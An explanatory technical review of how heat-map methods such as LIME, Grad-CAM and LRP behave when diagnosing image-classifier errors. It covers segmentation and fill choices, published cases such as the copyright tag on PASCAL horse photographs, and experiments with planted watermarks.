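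For a real photograph, those copies are far from the original. With 60 superpixels and a 50% chance of hiding each, more than 99% of the copies have between 20 and 40 superpixels hidden, and a copy with only one hidden almost never occurs. If snow and dog were two of the 60 and the rest were irrelevant, their weights would again be close to 0.35, even with the default kernel. LIME's explanations are meant to be local, but with these settings they mostly describe how the network responds to photographs with about half their content missing.

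*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) found that poor parameter choices can make LIME miss important features. Its proofs cover the version of LIME for tabular data. For linear models, this version's weights are proportional to the model's gradient, so LIME finds meaningful features when its parameters are well chosen.

### Where the superpixels fall

Garreau and Mardaoui also analysed a simple detector that outputs 1 when every part of a shape is visible and 0 otherwise. If the shape spans p superpixels and the kernel is wide, LIME gives each of them a weight of about 1/2^(p−1). In the snow-and-dog example, the wolf probability rises by 0.7 only when both superpixels are visible, so the formula gives each a weight of 0.7/2 = 0.35, which matches the earlier result.

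Now suppose the segmentation cuts the dog into three pieces and the network needs all of them. Four superpixels then have to be visible together, and the snow's weight falls to 0.7/8, or 0.0875, even though the photograph and the network haven't changed. Garreau and Mardaoui note that the weight is halved even when only a tiny part of the shape falls into another superpixel. An engineer therefore can't compare the weight of "snow" across two photographs unless the segmentations are similar.

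Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, measured how segmentation affects LIME on scanned pages. They trained a ResNet-50 to sort documents into 16 types and examined three it often confused: invoices, budgets and forms. They ran LIME repeatedly on each image with new random masks and compared the rankings of the regions. The average rank correlation was 0.43 with quickshift and 0.79 with SLIC, another general-purpose algorithm that produces more compact superpixels. It was 0.93 when each piece of text found by a text-recognition program was its own region. A plain 4-by-4 grid of rectangles reached 0.98, so much of the gain seems to come from having few regions. When they combined the text boxes with finer and finer grids, the correlation fell as low as 0.62.

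Segmentation also determined whether LIME exposed a shortcut. Many pages in this dataset carry class-specific identification codes, and earlier work that Telnoff and colleagues cite found that classifiers lose accuracy when the codes are obscured. In a sample of 60 pages, LIME with text boxes ranked the code first on 15. On those 15 pages, LIME with SLIC ranked part of the code among its top five regions only 5 times. On the other 10, the code's average rank was about 39. The researchers explain that SLIC merges the small code with the blank paper around it. An engineer who used only SLIC would probably have overlooked the shortcut on most of these pages. The comparison covers only pages where text boxes had worked, so it doesn't measure how often text boxes miss a code that SLIC would find.

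The linear fit was poor throughout, with R-squared averaging 0.56 for the text boxes, 0.39 for quickshift and 0.22 for SLIC. Quickshift's fit was better than SLIC's, although its rankings were much less repeatable. This may be because a model with many weights can fit random variation in the copies, which raises R-squared without making the explanation more accurate. Computing R-squared on masks that were not used in the fit avoids this problem.

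However the image is segmented, LIME can't show why the model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because hiding some superpixels leaves the rest sepia. The engineer would have to correct the colour of the whole photograph to find the cause. LIME could miss the effect of a scanner's tint, image noise or blur for the same reason.

### What fills the gap

To measure the effect of removing a region, LIME has to replace it with something else. If the fill resembles the region, the network's output hardly changes. Garreau and Mardaoui show this exactly for a linear model, where a superpixel's weight is the sum, over its pixels, of the model's coefficient times the difference between the pixel and its fill. A patch of white snow filled with its own average colour is still white, so its weight could be near zero even if the network relies on it.

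As with a grey rectangle in an intervention test, a fill that differs greatly from the region it replaces can change the prediction by itself. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) shows a photograph of a freight car that the network recognised with a probability of 0.832. When LIME painted parts of the background grey and left the car visible, the probability dropped to 0.003. The grey patches themselves may have caused the drop, so it does not show that the network relied on the background. Across 100,000 grey-filled copies of 200 photographs, the network classified about 20.5% as a jigsaw puzzle, a maze or hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom).

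Grey fill doesn't always remove the evidence. Agarwal and Nguyen cut the birds out of 1,000 photographs and filled the holes in several ways. An Inception network still named the right species in 13.3% of the pictures with grey holes, presumably because the bird's outline was visible. It named the right species in 26.4% when they blurred the birds and 8.9% when a generative model painted in a plausible background.

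They used this generative model, DeepFill, to fill the hidden superpixels in LIME and tested whether the maps became more repeatable. For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they ran LIME with five random seeds and 500 copies per run. With 50 superpixels, the average rank correlation between the maps was 0.57 for grey fill and 0.67 for generated fill. With 150 superpixels, the correlations were 0.16 and 0.38. They suggest that copies with grey fill often receive a probability near zero whichever superpixels are hidden, which leaves LIME little to fit except noise. Grey fill gave steadier maps mostly for birds and medium-sized objects, and generated fill mostly for scenes, close-ups and tiny objects.

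In a newer experiment, reported in *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) found the opposite. They ran each version of LIME ten times on 100 photographs and measured how well the runs agreed on the order of the ten most important superpixels, on a scale from 0 to 1. Standard LIME, which uses each superpixel's average colour, scored 0.889. A version with a newer generative model, LaMa, scored 0.852, and their reimplementation of the DeepFill version scored 0.723.

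The two experiments differ in the plain fill, the classifier and the measure of agreement, so their figures don't directly contradict each other, but they do rule out a general claim that generated fill makes LIME more repeatable. Lindl and colleagues offer two reasons for their result. Average colour always looks the same in a given superpixel, whereas generated content depends on which other superpixels are hidden. They had also widened each hole by five pixels, so neighbouring holes overlapped. In their test, DeepFill's copies were also less realistic than those filled with average colour, scoring 56.5 against 30.5 on a measure of distance from real photographs, where lower is better. LaMa scored 6.7.

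In a photograph of rose hips, quickshift left traces of the fruit around the edge of the hole, and LaMa used them to paint the rose hips back in. Widening the hole by eight pixels removed the fruit.

Repeatable maps can still be wrong. Lindl and colleagues tried eight plain fills on a photograph of a band-aid, including black, average colours and colours from the image's border. None of the eight maps ranked the band-aid as the most important superpixel, but the LaMa version did. The network's gradient suggests that it used the band-aid but does not prove it, and Lindl and colleagues chose the example to illustrate the problem. Even so, an engineer who reran the standard version with new seeds might have got the same unhelpful map each time.

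### Samples and seeds

LIME can highlight different regions of the same photograph from one run to the next, although Ribeiro and colleagues described it as fairly robust to sampling noise because of the distance weights. Vermeire and Martens (2020), in *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*, ran LIME ten times on each of 100 cat photographs, with 1,000 copies per run. Of all the superpixels that appeared in any of a photograph's ten explanations, an average of 68% appeared in every one. Some regions were therefore highlighted by chance, and a single map doesn't show which ones.

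Garreau and Mardaoui proved that LIME's weights settle around fixed values as the number of sampled copies grows. The number of copies that guarantees a given precision rises with the seventh power of the number of superpixels, so doubling the superpixels multiplies it by at least 128. It also rises steeply as the kernel narrows. This number is far too large to use for planning, since one factor alone is about 6 × 10²⁷ at the default kernel width, but experiments show the same trend. Telnoff and colleagues varied the number of copies from 100 to 8,000 and found that rankings became more consistent as it grew, and that images with many regions needed the most copies.

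Fixing the seed makes a map reproducible only by repeating the same random draw. An engineer learns more by running LIME with several seeds, keeping the regions that appear every time, and then checking which of them remain when the fill and the segmentation change. This variation could explain some of the weak agreement between LIME and Grad-CAM on chest X-rays. The engineer should use the same LIME settings for errors and correct predictions, as with the choice of layer in Grad-CAM.

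### Searching for the regions that reverse an error

Vermeire and Martens developed SEDC-T to find which regions would have to change for the network to give the right answer, which the largest LIME weights do not show. (SEDC stands for "Search for EviDence Counterfactual", and the T for a target class.) To diagnose a misclassification, the engineer sets the true class as the target. The program removes each superpixel on its own and checks whether the network now predicts the target. If no single removal is enough, it takes the one that most raised the target's score relative to the predicted class's and tries removing each of the other superpixels along with it. It keeps extending the most promising set until the network predicts the target or time runs out.

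Vermeire and Martens tested SEDC-T on the mistakes of MobileNet V2, a small ImageNet network. They ran the network on 29,275 images with 20 different labels and kept the five most common confusions for each label, which gave 2,121 misclassified images. Within 15 seconds per image, SEDC-T found a set of superpixels whose removal changed the prediction to the correct class in 1,831 cases, or 86%. The set contained the revolver's cylinder when the network had mistaken a revolver for a pencil sharpener, and clouds that looked like an exhaust plume when it had mistaken a beacon for a missile.

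The search failed on 36 of the 57 images that were labelled "mouse" (the computer device) but that the network had classified as "desk". All 36 showed both objects, so the supposed error was largely a problem with the label. The mouse was also small, so the program would have had to cut out much of the picture to remove the evidence for a desk. In one image of a desktop computer, removing everything except the mouse led the network to predict "fly".

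Unlike a ranking of regions, SEDC-T compares the wrong class with the right one and determines how many regions are needed to change the prediction. It also tests regions together, so it can detect that snow matters only when the dog is present. It gives the same answer on every run if the segmentation and the fill stay the same. For the 100 cat photographs, Vermeire and Martens removed LIME's top superpixels, taking as many as SEDC (the version without a target class) had needed to change the prediction. This changed the class in only 48.7% of cases. SEDC changed it in 100%, but only because it keeps removing superpixels until the class changes.

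SEDC-T can reverse an error without finding its cause. In the snow-and-dog example, hiding the snow leaves a wolf probability of 0.2, and the network correctly classifies the image as a husky. Hiding the dog instead gives the same result, although no husky is then visible. Nothing in SEDC-T favors either removal, and an engineer who saw only the second would learn nothing about the snow. The fill used to hide a region can also create evidence for the target class, as it did for the jigsaw puzzles.

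A search that tries many combinations may also find one that works by accident. The program found a suitable set for 86% of the images, but this figure doesn't measure how often it found the real cause. Running the same search towards a randomly chosen wrong class would show how easily the network's answer can be changed, but the experiment did not include this comparison. The engineer can check a result by covering the same regions with a different fill, and by looking for the same feature in other images with the same error. For the revolvers, Vermeire and Martens suggest training the network on more images that focus on the cylinder. They did not retrain it, so they don't know whether this would prevent the mistake.

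## Published cases in which heat maps explained errors

After drawing heat maps of errors, some researchers edited the images, corrected the labels or retrained the model. Of the cases described here, only the classifier of doctors and nurses has accuracy figures from before and after a repair. The best-known case, a copyright tag on photographs of horses, did not involve Grad-CAM or LIME.

### Mistakes that look reasonable

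Selvaraju and colleagues used Guided Grad-CAM to study VGG-16's mistakes on ImageNet and published four examples. In two of them the network's top prediction was wrong, and in the other two the true class was not among its top five. They write that people would struggle to explain some of these predictions without the map for the predicted class, and that the maps made the mistakes "seem justifiable". They did not test any of these explanations by covering the highlighted regions, or change the network or the labels.

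VGG-16's top prediction was wrong for 30.38% of the validation images, or about 15,000 photographs. Four examples chosen from that many errors can't show how often a heat map makes an error understandable.

Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the Grad-CAM map and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the output of guided backpropagation, an older method that traces gradients back to individual pixels. Selvaraju and colleagues note that guided backpropagation gives nearly identical pictures for different classes. The fine outlines in a Guided Grad-CAM map therefore depend very little on the class, and only the coarse Grad-CAM map determines which outlines remain visible. If the Guided Grad-CAM map for a wrong class shows a shape that resembles that class, the resemblance may simply be in the photograph. Drawing the map for a third, unrelated class is a quick check, because a shape that also appears there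 does not explain the error.

The comparable LIME example is a photograph of an acoustic guitar that the network classified as electric. LIME highlighted the fretboard, but Ribeiro and colleagues did not test whether it had caused the error, and they did not correct the classifier. They argue that such an explanation increases trust in the classifier even though its answer is wrong, because it shows that the network is not behaving unreasonably.

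The heat map doesn't fully support that conclusion. Acoustic guitars have fretboards too, so a network that uses the fretboard to tell the two kinds apart may well confuse them again. A highlight on a sensible part of the object makes some faults less likely, such as reliance on the background, but the engineer would have to check how the network classifies other acoustic guitars to learn whether the mistake recurs.

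### Doctors and nurses

Selvaraju and colleagues fine-tuned a VGG-16 pretrained on ImageNet to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 results for each word from an image search engine. The network did well on validation images from the same search engine but reached only 82% accuracy on the test images. Its errors included classifying several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors.

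The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the researchers concluded that the network had learned a gender stereotype. A possible explanation is that 78% of the doctors in the search results were men and 93% of the nurses were women. With 250 images per class, that is about 55 female doctors and 17 or 18 male nurses.

The researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, keeping the number of images per class the same, without first running an intervention test such as covering the faces or swapping them between pictures. The retrained network scored 90%. Its maps highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and the short sleeves of nurses' uniforms. They did so even in a picture of a nurse that the first network had classified correctly while its map highlighted her face.

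A rule that labeled every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would be right on 85.5% of images with the search engine's gender proportions, so a network could do well on those images without using clothing as evidence. On a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each class, the same rule would score 50%. If the test set was even roughly balanced, a network that scored 82% must have been using other evidence as well as gender.

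The improvement from 82% to 90% is hard to interpret. Selvaraju and colleagues describe the second figure as accuracy on "a more balanced test set", so the two networks may have been tested on different images. They also don't give the number of test images. If each figure came from a separate set of 100, the 8-point difference would be only about 1.6 times its standard error, which is weak evidence of improvement. With 500 images in each set, it would be more than three times the standard error.

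Because the classes stayed at 250 images, the gain did not come from more data. It may still have come from the new pictures themselves, which may have shown coats and stethoscopes more clearly than the ones they replaced. Retraining a second network with an equal number of new pictures in the old gender proportions would have shown whether the pictures or the gender balance caused the gain. Reporting accuracy separately for men and women would also have helped, because fixing this fault should mainly benefit female doctors and male nurses.

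Counting the errors by gender would have revealed this fault without a heat map, since most of them involved female doctors and male nurses. The count would have been more direct evidence than the maps, because a network that used age, expression, make-up or a surgical cap could produce the same highlighted face. The researchers could interpret the maps as a sign that the network used gender because they also knew which people it misclassified.

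But someone has to think of gender before counting errors by it. The heat maps gave the engineer a reason to check gender, and this help would matter more for a less obvious attribute. The maps also narrowed down which cue the network used. An error count can't distinguish a network that relies on faces from one that relies on jewellery or body shape, since all of these go with gender in the training images. The distinction would have been essential if the engineer had planned to blur the faces, but it was unimportant for this repair because adding images of female doctors and male nurses weakens every such cue at once.

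### Wrong labels in telescope images

In the next case the researchers corrected the labels. In *Expediting DECam Multimessenger Counterpart Searches with Convolutional Neural Networks*, Shandonay, Morgan and colleagues (2021) trained networks to look for the visible counterparts of gravitational-wave and neutrino events. Software subtracts an older image of the sky from a new one, so that only changes should remain. If the two images are slightly misaligned, the subtraction leaves a bright patch beside a dark one, which astronomers call a bad subtraction, and the software can wrongly detect the bright patch as a new object. A single field of view typically produces about 10,000 detections, most of them false, and the networks were meant to reduce the number that people have to inspect.

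Six experts had sorted the training images by eye into five classes, including bad subtractions and new objects inside a host galaxy. In early tests, the network seemed to misclassify many bad subtractions. When the researchers looked more closely at these errors, they began to suspect that some labels were wrong. They drew Grad-CAM maps only after that.

The maps highlighted the same features that the experts used, such as a point of light at the centre or a pair of bright and dark patches. Shandonay and colleagues concluded that the network was right in these cases, and they corrected the labels. Most of the affected images showed faint bad subtractions or new objects very close to the centre of their galaxy, which the experts had found hard to agree on. Shandonay and colleagues do not report how many labels they changed or compare accuracy before and after. The finished network for bad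 subtractions had an accuracy of 92%.

The map alone cannot have shown whether the label or the network was wrong. Suppose the network classifies an image as "bad subtraction", the label is "new object", and the map highlights a faint bright-and-dark pair. The label may be wrong, or the object may be real and the network too sensitive to a slight misalignment. The map would look the same in both cases, so the experts have to look at the image again to decide. The map may have helped them find the deciding feature, which is useful when that feature is a few pixels wide. Grad-CAM's highlights are also not guaranteed to reflect what this network used, because it passes its flattened feature maps through several fully connected layers.

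Correcting labels in this way is risky if reviewers re-examine only the images on which the network and the label disagree, because every correction then moves the labels towards the network's answers. Suppose a network gets 90 of 100 validation images right according to the labels, and reviewers decide that 4 of the 10 errors were labelling mistakes. Measured accuracy rises to 94% although the network has not changed, and any wrong labels among the 90 agreements stay in place. Reviewers who can see the network's answer and a persuasive map may also accept that answer too easily in doubtful cases. It would be safer to mix the disputed images with undisputed ones and have the experts relabel them all without seeing the prediction or the map.

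*Identifying Transients in the Dark Energy Survey using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) describes a similar project that found its wrong labels by comparing models. Several networks made confident mistakes on the same images. Of the images in one group that the first network got badly wrong, three other networks put between 65.8% and 72.5% in the same category, and a random forest, a different kind of model, put 26.8% there. The researchers found that about 90% of a small subset of the first network's confident errors had the wrong label. They had drawn the examples of false detections at random from all detections, so some mislabeling was likely. This fits Guo's finding that wrong labels are especially common among the ImageNet images that every classifier misclassifies. Comparing models also produces a list of suspect images in seconds, whereas someone has to inspect heat maps one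 at a time.

*DeepShadows* (2020) describes a related use of Grad-CAM, on a network that separates faint, diffuse galaxies from false detections. The researchers drew maps for galaxies and false detections that the network had confidently classified, both correctly and incorrectly, so readers can compare errors with correct predictions. They chose examples at random within each of these four groups, which gives a fairer impression of the maps than a hand-picked error does. They too concluded that the network could sometimes correct the human label.

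### The tag on the horse photographs

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that gave the right answer for the wrong reason. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its owner's body language. The classifier, which was not a neural network, learned from PASCAL VOC 2007, an earlier edition of the PASCAL photographs with 9,963 images. It measured edge patterns in many small patches of each image, summarised them as a list of numbers called a Fisher vector, and passed the list to 20 linear detectors, one per class.

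Grad-CAM can't be applied to this classifier, which has no convolutional layer. LIME could be, but the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts from the detector's output f(x) and works backwards through the calculation, dividing the output among the inputs of each step until it reaches the pixels. The shares R(p) of all pixels p then add up to the output:

Σ R(p) = f(x).

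At first, the classifier showed no visible error. It detected horses almost as well as a neural network that the researchers had trained for comparison, with an average precision of 80.45% against the network's 81.60%. Average precision measures how well a detector ranks images that contain the object above those that don't. Over all 20 classes, the neural network was far ahead, at 72.12% against 59.99%. An attentive engineer might have wondered why the weaker model detected horses so well, although the two models also had similar scores on chairs and sofas.

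For some horse photographs, the LRP map of the Fisher vector classifier was brightest in the bottom left corner, which contained a copyright tag. The researchers then searched the dataset and found similar tags on about 20% of the horse images. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisers had collected the photographs automatically from Flickr, where horse pictures often carried such tags, and neither they nor the competition's participants had noticed the tags for many years.

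This diagnosis is the best tested of the cases here because Lapuschkin and colleagues tried both removing and adding the tag. When they erased it from a horse photograph, the classifier no longer detected a horse, which shows that it needed the tag for that photograph. The highlight in the corner of the heat map disappeared, and the rest of the map stayed the same. Adding the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow was enough to make the classifier falsely detect a horse. Erasing the tag hardly changed the neural network's output for the horse photograph.

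The researchers showed this on a few example images but did not measure how many horse detections depended on the tag. Detections in the four fifths of horse photographs without a tag could not have depended on it. To see what else the classifier used, they developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which computes maps for all the images of a class and groups similar ones. The horse maps formed four groups. One highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other surroundings of a riding competition. The other two highlighted the tag, one in upright photographs and one in wide ones. Removing the tag from the training data would therefore still leave the hurdles as a cue.

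LRP also helped to explain an ordinary error by the same classifier, which misclassified a shipwreck on land as "aeroplane". The classifier's maps for other boat pictures mostly highlighted the water along the bottom of the image and gave negative values to sails in front of the horizon. The map for the shipwreck showed strong evidence against "boat". The missing water is the likely cause, though pasting the wreck onto a sea would have been a better test than a single unusual photograph. Grad-CAM keeps only positive values, so it would have hidden the negative evidence, which was the most informative part of this map.

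Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons why the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag. The classifier describes eight areas of the image separately (the whole picture, three strips and four quarters), so it can learn to associate a pattern in one area with "horse". The training set was also small and not very varied, whereas the neural network had first been trained on the much larger ImageNet, which includes zebras and sorrel horses.

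The case includes a diagnosis but no correction. Switching to the neural network would count as a repair in practice, but it is not a controlled comparison, because the network differed in design, earlier training and PASCAL images, which came from the 2012 edition. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) reports that a VGG-16, which is also a neural network, relied on the tag after training on PASCAL VOC 2007. The evidence comes from a variant of LRP that produces a range of maps for one image to reflect uncertainty in the network. The tag on a horse photograph still stood out near the bottom of that range. This makes it less likely that the highlight was a fluke of one map, but it does not replace erasing the tag and checking the prediction.

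*Software for dataset-wide XAI* recreates the analysis of the Fisher vector classifier with publicly available programs, so other engineers can group their own models' heat maps the same way. This makes the method easier to check, but it adds no evidence on whether removing the tag would improve a model.

### Grouping errors before drawing maps

In the cases above, people noticed a pattern by looking through individual maps. *UDIS* (Krishnakumar, Prabhu and colleagues, 2021) first searches for groups of similar images on which a classifier does badly, then draws Grad-CAM maps only for those groups.

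They tested this on a ResNet-50 that judged whether people were smiling in photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits labelled with attributes such as hair colour. They built in the fault on purpose, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with their husky–wolf classifier. In the training images they selected, people with black hair were more often smiling and people with other hair colours were more often not. The network still reached 93% accuracy on test data, so the fault could not be detected from overall accuracy.

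UDIS first takes the values that the network computes for each test image just before the class scores. It treats every image as a group of its own and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union adds the least variation. To decide where to stop, it uses the silhouette score, which for one image is

s = (d(near) − d(own)) / max(d(near), d(own)),

where d(own) is the average distance to the other images in its group and d(near) is the average distance to those in the nearest other group. The program chooses the grouping with the highest average score, with 5 to 100 images per group. It then discards every group whose accuracy is more than two thirds of the overall accuracy, which here means above 62%, and lists the rest from worst to best. Alongside each one it displays the most similar group on which the network does well.

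Lee, Hoffman and colleagues (2022), in *VISCUIT*, built an interactive program on top of UDIS and applied it to a smile classifier with the same built-in fault. Several of the worst-classified groups consisted of people with black hair. In one of these groups, the Grad-CAM map of an example image highlighted the forehead near the hair, while the map of an example from a similar but well-classified group highlighted the mouth. A table of predictions for the badly classified group showed that the network had classified many unsmiling people as smiling. Lee and colleagues present this as the work of an imaginary user who already suspects that hair colour causes the errors and ends up certain of it.

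The certainty is premature, even though the researchers knew what fault they had built in, because on a coarse grid a highlight on the forehead could come from either the forehead or the hair. Recolouring the hair in the same photographs and checking whether the classifier's answer changed would have been a direct test. The researchers could also have used CelebA's labels to report accuracy separately for smiling and unsmiling people, with and without black hair. Those four numbers would have exposed the fault without UDIS's grouping or heat maps. UDIS is meant for datasets that lack such labels, so these results show how it behaves on a known fault but don't establish that it was the best way to find this one.

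A second example from the same program comes closer to a real discovery. The network was right on only 40% of the images in one group, and it wasn't obvious what those images had in common. The map of one of them highlighted the background instead of the face. Another display showed some of the network's channels responding to text and to textures that didn't belong to faces. After brightening the dark images, the imaginary user could see that they showed smiling athletes in stadiums. This description is specific enough to test, either by putting the same faces in front of a plain background or by training on more pictures of smiling athletes, but Lee and colleagues' example includes neither test.

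Searching hundreds of groups for the worst ones will also turn up some that are bad by chance. If the errors of a 93% accurate network were scattered at random, about 4% of all groups of five images would contain at least two errors and fall below the 62% limit. Larger groups are much less likely to fall below it by chance. An engineer who finds a suspicious group should collect new images that fit its description and see whether accuracy is low on those too. Images that the network treats as similar and whose labels mostly differ from its prediction could share a labelling mistake, so the labels are worth checking first.

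Grouping similar errors still gives stronger evidence than the guitar photograph or the four ImageNet errors, because it is much harder to invent an explanation that fits 30 errors than one that fits a single error.

### Causes that inspection missed

Lapuschkin and colleagues report a clear case in which visual inspection failed. After looking at LRP maps for all 20 PASCAL classes, they judged that their neural network relied on the objects themselves. They later used SpRAy and found that the maps for aeroplanes fell into unusually distinct groups, one of which had highlights along the borders of the image.

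The cause was how the images had been prepared. The network needs square inputs, so the software had filled the space beside each photograph by repeating its outermost pixels. For aeroplanes this mostly produced plain blue areas, which few other classes have, and the network had learned to use them. When the researchers filled the space differently, the network's output changed considerably. The maps had shown this evidence from the start, but people who expected to see aeroplanes did not notice it.

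Teams rarely publish separate reports of failures like this. The padding shortcut was reported because the same team later found it another way and could present it as a success of SpRAy. A team has no case to publish if it sees nothing unusual in its maps and deploys a faulty model, or if it blames the background, replaces it and finds that the errors continue. The published cases therefore show that tags, stereotypes and wrong labels cause or hide errors, and that a heat map can help someone find the cause. They can't be used to estimate how often an engineer who follows a heat map will reach the right diagnosis.

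Estimating how often heat maps correctly explain errors would require a random sample of errors, rather than ones chosen for their interesting maps. An engineer would write down the cause each map suggests before running any test, then edit the image and record whether the prediction changed as expected. The share of confirmed diagnoses would be the maps' success rate. Comparing it with the success rate of a second engineer who diagnosed the same images without maps would show how much the maps contributed.

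## Experiments with planted artefacts

The published cases can't show how often heat maps mislead, because nobody knew in advance what those classifiers relied on. Experimenters avoid this problem by planting an artefact. They add a mark, such as a watermark, to some of the training images and control how often it appears in each class. If the mark is more common in one class, the network can learn it as a shortcut. Before drawing the heat maps, they check that it did by testing whether performance drops on images in which the mark no longer goes with the class.

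A heat map that highlights a planted watermark is weak evidence that the network relies on it, unless the experimenters also test the method on a network that doesn't. A method that highlighted every sharp-edged object would highlight the watermark in both networks. *AttributionLab* (2023) warns of confirmation bias, since people who see a highlighted object tend to conclude that the network used it.

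Heat maps can fail in three ways. In a false alarm, the map highlights a mark that the network did not learn as a shortcut, and the engineer repairs a fault that doesn't exist. In a missed cause, the map doesn't highlight something in the picture that the network relies on. The third failure occurs when the cause has no location in the picture, so even a perfectly faithful map can't highlight it.

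### A watermark on cats and dogs

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested for false alarms with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They made three versions of the dataset. In the confounded version, a pale, translucent watermark consisting of a logo and some text appeared on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs. In the balanced version, it appeared on half of each class, and the last version had no watermark. For each version, they trained small convolutional networks from five random starting points on each of five random splits of the images.

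They measured performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. In this experiment, AUROC is the probability that the network gives a random dog picture a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

The confounded network scored 0.92 on test images with the same 80/20 split, but only 0.79 when half of each class had the watermark. It had therefore learned to use the watermark, but it had also learned something about the animals, because a rule based on the watermark alone would have scored 0.80 and 0.50 on these tests.

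Clark and colleagues then drew maps of every test image with and without the watermark. To measure how strongly a map highlighted the watermark, they took the absolute value of each pixel's importance and computed

relative importance = (average over the watermark's pixels) / (average over all pixels).

A value of 1 means the watermark stood out no more than the rest of the picture. The table shows the results for cat pictures with Integrated Gradients. This method adds up gradients as the image changes step by step from a blank baseline to the real picture.

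| Watermark in training | AUROC, same kind of test images | AUROC, watermark on half of each class | Relative importance, watermark present | Relative importance, watermark absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.92 | 0.79 | 1.89 | 1.11 |
| Half of each class | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.72 | 1.03 |
| None | 0.90 | 0.87 | 2.44 | 1.17 |

The maps highlighted the watermark for all three networks, and most strongly for the one trained without watermarks. The other four methods (Deconvolution, Gradient SHAP and two versions of LRP, the method used in the horse-photograph diagnosis) ranked the networks in the same order. An edge-detection filter, which uses no network, gave the watermark a relative importance of 1.79 on cat pictures.

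Across the three trainings, the watermark's presence in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variance in relative importance, depending on the method. When Clark and colleagues compared only the confounded and balanced networks, the watermark's link to the class explained 2% to 3% of that variance.

The second figure makes the maps look slightly worse than they were because it pools watermarked and unwatermarked pictures, and the large difference between those groups increases the total variance. Judging from the published means and standard errors, the link to the class explains roughly 9% to 19% of the variance among watermarked pictures alone. Even this would not help an engineer much, because the engineer usually has only one network and nothing to compare it with, and any cut-off high enough to clear the network trained without watermarks would also clear the confounded one.

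### Why the watermark stood out

For some methods, much of the effect came from how the computer stores brightness. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the coding reversed, so that 1 stood for the darkest value and 0 for the lightest. The pictures looked the same and the retrained networks performed about as well. But with Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP, the watermark now lowered the importance of the area it covered. With Integrated Gradients, the same happened for the confounded and balanced networks.

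This happens because Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the difference between the pixel and a baseline that is normally zero. Under the reversed coding, a pale watermark has values near zero, so the method gives it little importance even if the network depends on it. Grad-CAM multiplies gradients by feature maps instead of pixel values, and LIME compares a region with its fill, so neither has this fault. Deconvolution and the other version of LRP still highlighted the watermark after the reversal, which suggests that they respond to its edges.

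Some highlights in this experiment were faithful, however. The network trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean pictures, 0.87 when half of each class had the watermark, and 0.85 when 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had it. This pattern suggests that the unfamiliar logo pushed the network's answers towards "cat". If so, a map that highlights the logo correctly shows what the output depends on, even though the network has not learned a shortcut and an engineer would find no watermarks in its training data.

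The balanced network is a clearer example of a false alarm, because its AUROC was about 0.89 however the watermark was distributed. But a network can still use the watermark's pixels to in effect subtract the logo from the animal underneath. Such a feature, which statisticians call a suppressor, carries no information about the class but helps the network read the features that do. Clark and colleagues point out that "correcting" such a network would be unnecessary and could make it less accurate.

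In each case, the maps were inconclusive, but comparing test scores on confounded and balanced images exposed the shortcut directly. An engineer can run a similar test by removing a suspicious mark from the misclassified images. Clark and colleagues suspect that the tag on the horse photographs stood out in the LRP maps partly because it was conspicuous. That would make the maps weaker evidence but would not undermine the diagnosis, which rests on erasing the tag and pasting it elsewhere.

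The experiment tested neither Grad-CAM nor LIME, and it used absolute values, which hide whether a pixel raised or lowered the class score. Suppose two pixels of the watermark contribute +3 and −3 to the "dog" score in one network, and +3 and +3 in another. The absolute total is 6 in both, although the watermark raises the "dog" score only in the second. LIME gives each superpixel a single signed weight, and Grad-CAM keeps only positive totals, so either might separate the confounded network from the balanced one better than these five methods did. However, Grad-CAM can give false alarms, as it did when it highlighted the blind strip of the masked VGG-16.

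### Marks that the network had to use

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, tested whether Grad-CAM and LIME miss features that cause a classifier's predictions. One of the researchers, Marco Tulio Ribeiro, had co-developed LIME.

A planted mark does not guarantee reliance. Even if every picture of one bird species has a watermark, a network may learn to recognise the bird and ignore the watermark, and a map that leaves the watermark dark would then be correct. Zhou and colleagues removed this possibility by changing the labels. They kept each label with probability r and otherwise swapped it for the other class. A network that ignores the mark then has an expected accuracy of at most

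max(r, 1 − r).

With r = 0.5 the labels are random, so the bird in a picture doesn't help predict its label. The experimenters then added the mark to every picture with the new positive label. With 200 test pictures, a network that ignored the mark would have less than a 1 in 10⁴³ chance of reaching 95% accuracy.

They used photographs of bird species that are easily confused, and planted five kinds of mark: a text watermark, blur around the edges, a darker centre, a stripe of shifted colour and a stripe of random pixels. They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks, each on a random pair of species and a random kind of mark, and kept the 70% that exceeded 95% accuracy. For each map they computed

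share = Σ |s(i)| over the marked region / Σ |s(i)| over the whole image,

where s(i) is the value that the map gives pixel i. For the watermark, whose position varied, the region was the whole rectangle in which it could appear.

Nearly all of these networks' accuracy came from the mark, so the heat maps should have placed close to 100% of their total in the marked region. None of the five methods consistently came close. SHAP, which estimates each part's average contribution across many combinations of parts, did best on average. When the marked region covered 40% of the picture, SHAP placed 69% of its total there, compared with 40% for a map of random values. Grad-CAM, LIME, plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image, did worse on average.

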